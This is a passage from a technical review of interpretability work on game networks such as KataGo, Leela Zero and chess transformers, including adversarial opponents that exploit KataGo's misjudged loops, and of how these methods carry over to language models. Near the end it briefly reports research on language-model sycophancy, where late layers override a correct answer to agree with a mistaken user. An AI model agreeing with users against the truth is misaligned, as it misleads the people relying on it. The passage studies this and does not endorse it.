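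Researchers also changed one or two stones on a board to open or close a loop of stones, then compared how KataGo networks evaluated the two versions. The change barely affects the score and doesn't affect which groups can survive or which moves are best. Many of the networks still evaluate the two boards very differently, so the loop itself must affect the evaluation.

Wu's hypothesis is that the network counts the same features repeatedly as information travels around the loop. He originally described this for liberties, but expects the same error with eyes, the empty spaces that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. To count eyes in a long group, a convolutional network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone. In a simplified version, stone $i$ has $e_i$ eyes next to it and adds them to the count from the stone before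 it:

$$r_i^{(t+1)} = e_i + r_{i-1}^{(t)}$$

All counts start at zero. In a row of 12 stones with one eye, the last stone has the correct total of 1 after 12 steps, and further steps change nothing. If the same stones form a ring, the count keeps going around. After 24 steps every stone has a total of 2, so the group looks safe. Leela Zero's 81 convolutions could carry the count around a ring of 20 stones four times. This method gives correct totals for ordinary groups. Wu estimates that large loops that aren't already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training would rarely penalise the mistake.

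Eyes are easier to study than liberties because two eyes make a group safe whatever surrounds it, while the number of liberties a group needs depends on its neighbours. KataGo also receives low liberty counts as input, so it doesn't have to compute whether a group is nearly out of liberties. This may be why its estimate often drops sharply just before the capture.

### Evidence from inside the network and from transformers

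Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing activations on boards with open and closed loops. In layer 26, two or three channels differed clearly across the whole board. These channels showed no unusual difference when the changed stone neither opened nor closed a loop. The same channels changed when Wu later trained KataGo on positions with loops.

These channels may simply represent the predicted winner. That would explain why they changed over the whole board and why the sign of their activations depended on whose turn it was. Differences between the original and retrained networks also appear earlier, especially from about layer 21, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that layer 26 may not be the root cause. They compared activations but did not patch them, so they can't tell which differences affect the value.

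Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a 16-layer vision transformer for Go by self-play and found that it also misjudged loops, even on 11 by 11 boards. Attention can connect distant points directly, so this result suggests that the problem does not come only from passing information between neighbouring points. They concluded that convolutions are not the cause and that self-play training is a more likely explanation. A program that only plays itself may never have to distinguish a loop from other groups.

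The experiment shows that the error can occur without convolutions, but convolutions could still make it worse. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing transformer blocks with residual blocks reduced the success rate of Wang and colleagues' opponent from 70.44% to 23.91% in a test based on 24 games. The transformer result also doesn't rule out repeated counting, since attention layers could learn to add up information along neighbouring stones.

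### Later defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with loops, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. After about five months, Wang and colleagues' original opponent won only 5.9% of games against a 60-block network without search. But when they continued training it against such networks, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

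Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One alternated between training KataGo and training its opponent for nine rounds, and the other used the vision transformer. The table shows how newly trained opponents did when they exploited loops.

| Network | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
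| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked well against the opponents it had trained on, but new opponents found other loops that the networks misjudged. A human player would see only minor differences between these loops, which suggests that the extra training corrected the evaluation of particular shapes without teaching the network a general way to count. The nine rounds of training did make attacks harder. One new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defended network's computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

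In the discussion of *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, Wu argued that the particular variant an opponent uses means little. Loops can differ in size, eye type and whether the stones inside them are alive, and an opponent that has found one weakness that works has little reason to look for another. A single successful opponent is therefore poor evidence of the overall error rate.

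Tseng and colleagues also found an error unrelated to loops. The December 2023 network gave away two stones in situations where the superko rule prevented it from recapturing. It lost 91% of games this way at 512 visits. KataGo has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, so giving the network a rule as input does not guarantee that it will account for the rule several moves ahead.

More recently, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, adapted from a podcast interview, still lists circular groups among things Go programs struggle with. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published results from playing specially trained opponents against KataGo's new transformer networks.

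### How to test for repeated counting

Nobody seems to have confirmed Wu's hypothesis inside a network. Leela Zero would be a good network to test first because it also misjudges loops and has no pooling or liberty inputs that would offer a shortcut.

The test positions should contain groups with zero, one or two eyes. Each group should appear in two versions, one forming a closed loop and one with the loop opened, that differ by as few stones as possible. A solver or a Go expert would confirm that opening the loop does not change whether the group survives. One would then train a probe at each layer to count eyes, using only groups without large loops, and apply it to the groups that form closed loops.

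If the network counts the same eye again each time around the loop, one eye should become two or more, but zero eyes should stay zero. If it also evaluates loops without any full or partial eyes as safe, eye-counting can't be the whole explanation. The error should also appear in later layers for larger loops, because the count needs more blocks to return to its starting point. In Leela Zero, a count that has to follow 24 stones needs at least 12 blocks, unless diagonal shortcuts reduce the number.

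If the probe finds the predicted counts, the next step is patching. The experimenter would replace only the activations' component along the probe's direction, at the group's stones, with its value from the open version. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* expresses the effect in its ladder experiment as a percentage, and the experimenter can do the same here using the pre-tanh score instead of a move's log probability. If the effect is close to 100% for the eye count and close to zero for random directions of the same size, the inflated count explains most of the misjudgement. Blocking the count at a single stone in an early layer should also reduce the misjudgement, and about equally well anywhere on the loop, because breaking the loop at any point turns it into a row.

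Repeating the measurement on the vision transformer would help separate the two explanations. Attention can carry a count across the board in one layer, so the error doesn't have to appear later for larger loops. If the probe finds inflated eye counts in the transformer too, convolutions aren't necessary for repeated counting. If it finds correct counts but the value is still wrong, the transformer misevaluates loops for a different reason.

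## How far the methods carry over to language models

Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Most are transformers, like the newer chess networks, and their last layer also turns activations into a score for every possible output. Three claims about the two kinds of network are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the same methods work on both. Another is that the same findings appear in both, for example that a network stores a quantity in a place it otherwise hardly uses. The strongest is that a method's success on game networks predicts its success on language models, so researchers could test it on a Go network before relying on it elsewhere.

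The methods work on both language models and game-playing networks, because several of them came from language models. The logit lens was introduced for language models in 2020, and Du applied it to Leela Zero three years later. Path patching was also used on language models first. The methods' success in Go shows that they don't depend on anything specific to text, but it isn't new evidence that they work on text.

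At least one technique could carry over from chess to language models. Jenner and colleagues used a smaller chess network to help select difficult puzzles and subtle changes to them. Jenner thinks this filter could be useful beyond chess. For a language model, it would mean keeping only the prompts that a large model answers correctly and a small one doesn't. The components that matter for these prompts would then help explain why the larger model is better.

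### Policy head and unembedding matrix

The counterpart of the policy head is the unembedding matrix, which has one row $u_m$ for each token $m$ in the vocabulary. If $h_t$ is the last layer's activation vector at the latest token, the logit of $m$ as the next token is

$$\ell_m = u_m \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_t)$$

where LN is the final normalisation. As in Leela Zero, only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so it is again safer to compare two logits than to rely on one.

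However, the entries of $u_m$ can't be drawn as a picture, because they correspond to coordinates of a vector and have no location. Each of the 722 weights in Leela Zero's pass row is tied to a point on the board, so Du could find the bright top row just by looking at them.

The logit lens also covers less of a language model. Sandmann and colleagues point out that it decodes only one token position there, while in Leela Chess Zero it uses all 64 squares, as the policy head does. A language model may have already computed the answer at an earlier token in the same layer without having copied it to the latest one. The lens at the latest token would then not show the answer.

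### The pass move and the end of the text

A language model's end-of-text token is only partly like a pass in a board game. The token stops the output, much as two passes stop a game of Go, but in Othello a player passes when they have no legal move, and the game often continues. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a small transformer on records of Othello games, with separate tokens for passing and for the end of the record. On the 6 by 6 board, tokens 0 to 35 are squares, 36 is the pass and 38 is the end.

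The training targets differ too. Leela Zero's pass probability predicts how often a search would choose to pass, while a language model's end-of-text probability, at least before reinforcement learning, predicts where the texts in its training data stopped.

Nor does the end-of-text token need a storage place like Leela Zero's top row. Its logit is another row of the unembedding matrix, multiplied by the same vector as every other row. The weights therefore can't show which parts of the text made ending more likely, but patching could. One would take two answers of equal length, one complete and one that breaks off before its conclusion, copy activations between them one token at a time, and measure

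$$\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_m$$

where $m$ is the most likely continuation. Both versions should end with the same punctuation mark, or the test might only detect a full stop. As it stands, the comparison between passing and ending a text is an analogy.

### Board edges and tokens with little content

Du conjectured that Leela Zero uses the edge of the board to store information about passing because most games use the edge less than the rest of the board. In a text, the first token or a punctuation mark might seem to offer similar free space.

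The first token can't play this role in a standard language model. Attention only goes backwards, so the activations at the first token can't contain information about the rest of the text. The activations at a punctuation mark can contain information about everything before it, and those at the last token of a prompt can contain information about the whole prompt. In the chess transformers, every square can attend to every other.

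The best counterpart of the edge is therefore probably the end of the prompt, though it is useful for a different reason. The model can access the whole prompt from there, whether or not it needs the space for anything else. Recent studies of language models have also looked there for the model's chance of success, which is a property of the whole text.

### Value heads, critics and reward heads

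Reinforcement learning gives some language models a real counterpart to the value head. During this training, the model writes a response, a program or another model scores it, and the training raises the probability of responses that score better than expected. A critic supplies the expectation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic is often a value head attached to the language model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its usual form:

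$$V(s_t) = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Here $s_t$ is the text up to token $t$. Training minimises the squared difference between $V(s_t)$ and the reward the model receives. This value head has the same form as a linear probe and is simpler than Leela Zero's, which has two dense layers and a tanh.

Leela Zero's value head predicts the result of the network's own play, and a language model's critic predicts the reward for the model's own text. But Leela Zero's search uses the value to choose moves, while a language model can write text without its critic. Some training methods have no critic. GRPO, one of the most widely used of these, has the model answer each prompt several times and uses the average reward as the expected reward.

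A reward head is different again, because it scores a finished response. It typically learns from pairs in which people preferred one response, $y^+$, to another, $y^-$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change this loss. A reward of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, unlike a pre-tanh score of zero in Leela Zero, which means an even position. Anyone interpreting a reward head should compare responses to the same prompt.

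A language model without a value head may still have information about its chances. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, motivate this with a formula for an ideal policy that chooses better actions more often but not always:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of choosing action $a$, $V(s)$ is the value of the current state and $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. They suggest that a capable policy may therefore encode value. But under this formula the policy depends only on the differences between $Q$ values, so one can't calculate the value from it. With $\tau = 1$, two actions with $Q$ values of 3 and 2 get probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do two actions with values of −7 and −8. One has to look for the value in the activations instead.

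### A linear probe in place of a critic

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tested whether a linear probe could replace the critic. For each prompt, the language model wrote several responses, and a program marked each one right or wrong. The probe received averaged activations from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning in one response, along with measures of how uncertain the model was about each token. Its label was the average score of the other responses:

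$$\hat V_{-i}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Leaving out the response's own score $r_i$ means the probe has to predict how often the model solves the problem, and can't succeed just by recognising whether that response is correct.

They compared the probe with a separate critic as large as the language model. The comparison used four models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, and covered mathematics, programming, tool use and following instructions. The probe was about as accurate as the critic, and often more accurate. The comparison slightly favours the probe, which was given a complete response that the critic was not given. Still, it is good evidence that a simple linear readout can recover the expected reward, even in a model far larger than any of the game networks.

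Choi and colleagues then used the probe for training. A prediction that depends on a response would bias the update for that response, so they sampled two responses per prompt and used each one's activations to predict the baseline for the other. If one response is correct and the other's activations give a prediction of 0.6, the correct response gets credit for the remaining 0.4. Their method outperformed a strong variant of GRPO. The training algorithm uses the probe's prediction, so this result doesn't mean that the language model itself uses the value while writing.

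### Value in a few coordinates

Xu and colleagues trained a small two-layer probe to predict a language model's success from the activations at one layer, then kept only the input coordinates with the largest weights. The probe remained accurate with less than 1% of the coordinates. Its predictions were only moderately accurate before the model began its answer, but by the end of the answer the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

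They then set the top 1% of coordinates to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The intact model solved 75.2% of the problems.

| Layer | Value coordinates zeroed | Random coordinates zeroed | Coordinates from a next-token probe zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
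| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

The drop is large, but zero ablation can exaggerate the importance of coordinates whose values are large and nearly constant. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their coordinates may overlap with those that have large activations, and they call the causal evidence preliminary. Mean or resampling ablation would be a better test.

They also found that the damage was mostly limited to reasoning. Zeroing the coordinates in layer 2 lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed scores on two tests of factual knowledge by less than four percentage points. This suggests that the model didn't break down completely, but the damage could still be general, because a long solution gives small errors more chances to matter. If each of 100 steps has a 0.5% chance of a fatal error, about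 39% of solutions fail, while a factual answer of a few words would hardly be affected.

A second group of coordinates predicts changes in value. Xu and colleagues divided solutions into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success after each one by having the model finish the solution several times. They then trained a probe on the difference between successive estimates. In one example, a coordinate's activation dropped where the model made a logical mistake. The chess counterpart would be a change in the value head's estimate after a good or bad move.

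This pattern of storage doesn't match Leela Zero's. Du found that the weights from the trunk to the value board were spread over many channels, none of which had a clear role. Both kinds of network do hold information about their expected result, which is unsurprising for Leela Zero because it is trained directly to predict it.

### Position, basis and ground truth

Du could average activations over 50 boards because each point is the same location on the board in every game. In language models, the twentieth token might be a name in one prompt and a comma in the next, so researchers use prompts with a fixed template or align tokens by their role, such as the last token of a sentence's subject. Results obtained this way may not apply to text that doesn't fit the template.

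Language models also lack natural channels. In Leela Zero, the ReLU after each block gives individual channels a special status. In the usual language model, sublayers add their results to a running sum without such a step. One can rotate the whole sum and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the outputs, apart from small complications due to normalisation, so nothing in the design makes one coordinate more meaningful than a mixture of several.

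Training may still favour some coordinates, because common optimisers scale the update of each weight separately. This could explain why a few coordinates were enough in Xu and colleagues' experiments. They found that many of the same coordinates mattered in two models fine-tuned from the same base model. There is no reason to expect the same coordinate numbers to matter in models trained from different starting points, even if those models represent value in equivalent ways.

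The missing ground truth is harder to work around. A solver can prove which move wins a small Go endgame. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer, but the model's true chance of success still has to be estimated from samples. Choi and colleagues evaluated their probe against the average of eight responses. If the model solves a problem half the time, this average has a standard error of

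$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8}} \approx 0.18$$

so even a perfect probe would appear to make errors. For an essay or a piece of advice, there is usually no correct answer to compare with at all.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

Transformers trained only on written records of games fall between game-playing networks and language models. They have the architecture and training objective of a language model, but a program can reconstruct the board from each record.

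The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which predicts legal moves from the preceding ones. As Zhang recounts, Li and colleagues showed that a non-linear probe could recover the board from the model's activations and that changing these activations changed the predicted moves. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked if the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty".

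A little algebra explains why the labels matter. For an occupied square $p$, let $m(p)$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black, is

$$c(p) = t\,m(p)$$

A linear probe can add multiples of $t$ and $m(p)$, but it can't multiply them together, as a non-linear probe can. If the model stores $m(p)$, the signal for a linear colour probe changes sign every move, and the positive and negative cases cancel. The checkerboard causes the same problem in probing for ownership in Leela Zero, except that the sign changes from point to point. Leela Zero doesn't have the problem with colour because its input separates the player's own stones from the opponent's.

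A model may not compute the board in an orderly way even if the board can be recovered from it. Later work that Zhang cites describes Othello-GPT's computation as a bag of heuristics, many local rules that together usually give the right answer. Language models may do something loosely similar. Sandmann and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks solve arithmetic problems with collections of heuristics instead of a general algorithm.

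### Scoring sparse autoencoders on a board

Because language models have no natural channels, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to look for features. It works like the transcoders that Lin and colleagues trained on a chess network, but it reconstructs its own input instead of a sublayer's output. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features' activations, so that most features are zero for any given input. A program can check whether a board-game feature has a clear meaning, but judging a feature of ordinary text usually requires a person or another model.

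One benchmark uses about 1,000 properties of a chess position, from whether a player has a knight on f3 to whether any piece is pinned. For each property, it finds the feature with the highest F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and then averages these scores. Sparse autoencoders did much better on a trained chess model than on one with random weights. In a second test, which tries to reconstruct the board from high-precision features, they did worse than linear probes. The same approach worked well for whether an *en passant* capture, a special pawn move, was available (0.92), but poorly for whether there was a pinned piece (0.20).

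The second test also shows how much a score can depend on easy cases. Pieces often remain on their starting squares early in a game, so the length of the move record alone predicts much of the board. A sparse autoencoder on the first layer scored 0.52 when the test included pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when it excluded them.

When a sparse model reproduces a language model's activations imperfectly, researchers can't tell whether an unexplained behaviour comes from the language model or from the sparse model's errors. Replacing some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Zhang addressed this problem by using the small Othello model. Zhang's replacements left its accuracy at predicting legal moves almost unchanged, at between 99.3% and 99.6%.

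Zhang then used simple facts about the board and the previous moves to predict when each feature was active. With transcoders, the share of features predicted with an F1 above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the sixth and last. With sparse autoencoders, it fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. For 13% to 20% of features, the main problem seemed to be that the list of facts lacked a suitable description. Exact knowledge of the board therefore isn't enough to name every feature, even in a model that learned only the rules from random games.

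### Editing the board inside a chess model

If a probe has found the model's own representation of the board, its weights should also be usable for editing that representation. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) tested this on a 12-layer model trained on records of 94 million online chess games. The model received no information about the rules, yet its top move was legal 99.9% of the time.

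They trained linear probes to identify the piece on each square. To delete a piece, they took the probe's weight vector $w$ for that piece on that square and subtracted it from the activations:

$$h \to h - 0.5\,\lVert \mathrm{LN}(h)\rVert\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Each edit removed the piece that the model was most likely to move. If an edit works, the model should choose a move that is legal without that piece on the board. By a measure based on the probability of legal moves, edits with linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits with probes built on sparse autoencoders.

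In one example, the model gave a 75.8% probability to White's e4 pawn capturing a black pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues edited several squares at once so that the black pawns blocked the e4 pawn and it had nothing to capture. The model then gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn. This is hard to explain unless later layers use the edited directions.

Probes for the board state were most accurate in layers 6 to 8, at about 95% compared with 78% on the initial embeddings, but edits to the board state worked best in earlier layers. By the middle layers, the model may already have used the board to prepare its move, so a change there comes too late. Similarly, the layer where a probe best predicts deception in a language model might not be a good place to intervene.

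Davis and colleagues also compared activations after different move orders that lead to the same board. The activations were more alike in deeper layers, and in the last layer their average cosine similarity was 0.70 higher than that of random pairs. Game length may explain part of this, since move orders that reach the same position usually have the same number of moves. Comparing them with activations from other games of equal length would be a stricter test. If the result holds, an edit found for one move order should work for another, which partly makes up for the lack of a fixed board in the input.

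### Language models that learn tic-tac-toe

The models in these experiments were trained only on a game. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, instead used GRPO to train ordinary language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can calculate the best moves in all of them. The models received a description of the board, wrote their reasoning and then gave a move.

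After training, the models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setting. The original models did so in 0.4% to 8.0%, even when the researchers forced them to answer in the required format. But the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words.

Nagar and Tan also ran a test much like Du's comparison of rotated Go boards. When boards were rotations or reflections of each other, the models chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time, whether or not those boards were in the training data. Some of these differences are harmless because many positions have several equally good moves, but a model that had learned the game's symmetry should be more consistent.

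Linear probes on the middle layer of the best model gave almost the same results before and after training. None of the six scores that Nagar and Tan report for this layer changed by more than 0.005. Even before training, the probes perfectly predicted whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They were less accurate for strategic situations, such as having to block a winning move. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning neither adds nor removes information about these concepts and only changes how prominent it is.

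That conclusion may be too broad. The probes used activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reasoning. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that if training taught the model to work out threats while writing, the probes would miss that ability. They also tested only small models and a fixed list of concepts.

To find where the model computes its move, researchers patched activations between the two boards in each of 100 similar pairs with different best moves. Without a patch, the model played the other board's best move in 10 cases. Replacing the activations at the answer position after layer 25 of 28 with the other board's raised this to 66. Activations from an unrelated board changed the prediction in only 12 cases.

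Patching the same position in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, but these layers may still process the board. The tokens describing the original board were still in the prompt, and later attention layers could copy information from them to the answer position, overwriting the patch. Patching the tokens that describe the board would show when the model processes them. Similarly, if patching the top row in Leela Zero has no effect at an early block, the pass information may still be elsewhere on the board.

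At every layer, probes perfectly separated boards that can occur in a game from boards that can't, but the models still suggested ordinary moves on the impossible boards. Nagar and Tan interpret this as a gap between what the models represent and how they act. However, the probe task was easy. Only 568 of the 14,205 impossible boards have a possible number of X's and O's, so on the rest a probe only needs to detect that the counts are wrong. Repeating the test with only those 568 as the impossible boards would show whether the models represent anything deeper about legality.

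### Correct answers that later layers override

Sandmann and colleagues cite two parallels in language models to the overridden chess puzzles. Halawi and colleagues (2024) found that correct answers in intermediate layers can be overridden when the prompt contains false examples. A 2026 paper by Wang and others, unrelated to the attacks on KataGo, reports a similar effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

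In both chess networks and language models, an intermediate layer can give the right answer when the output doesn't, but the reasons may differ. Suppose a prompt shows several film reviews with the wrong labels and asks for the next label. A language model is trained to continue text, and the most likely continuation may well be another wrong label. Late layers that replace the right label with a wrong one would then be consistent with the training objective. In chess, the search that produced the training targets puts most of its visits on the correct move, so late layers that replace that move go against the training objective.

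If the reward head used in training scores agreement with a mistaken user above an honest response, the override seen in sycophancy is a result of the reward. If it scores the honest response higher, the override is a failure to generalise, as in chess. One could check this by scoring both responses with the original reward head, as Sandmann and colleagues did when they reran the search on every forgotten puzzle.

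With a language model, researchers can remove a false example or a user's opinion from the prompt and see whether the correct answer returns. The chess positions contain nothing comparable, which is one reason Sandmann and colleagues had to steer the activations to test their explanation. They leave open whether language models also override solutions in areas such as mathematical reasoning, which would be a good place to look because it has problems with checkable answers.

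### Can games predict what will work?

After working on Leela Zero, Du was optimistic about interpreting larger models. Leela Zero is a real, superhuman network that nobody designed to be easy to understand, and simple plots revealed a lot about it. But language models lack some of the features that made those plots informative, especially the persistent channels and the fixed board. The work with probes supports Du's optimism more directly because it doesn't depend on either feature.

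Jenner is more reserved and considers the chess results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". Finding evidence of look-ahead was easier than he expected and required little understanding of how the network computes it. He also thinks the chess network is unlikely to contain a general search with a separate, replaceable goal, which is the kind of search that matters most in arguments about dangerous AI systems. In his view, a vague description of an algorithm would probably have little direct use for safety.

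The case for using games as testbeds is that they have exact answers, which can expose a bad method before anyone applies it where errors are harder to notice. This doesn't require game networks and language models to be alike in every way. Sparse autoencoders are an encouraging example. They did worse than linear probes on the chess benchmark and in the editing experiments, and Davis and colleagues cite other recent work that questions whether they add much to existing tools. But a method can fail on games for reasons that don't apply to text, or succeed because the game is so regular.

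A few matching results aren't enough to show how well a method's success on game networks predicts its success on language models. One could test a dozen interpretability methods on game transformers and on language models, using tasks with known answers, and compare how the methods rank in each setting. With twelve methods, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.6 to be significant at the 5% level. The answer should depend on the whole prompt in some tasks and on a single token in others, because the game networks handle these two kinds of information very differently.
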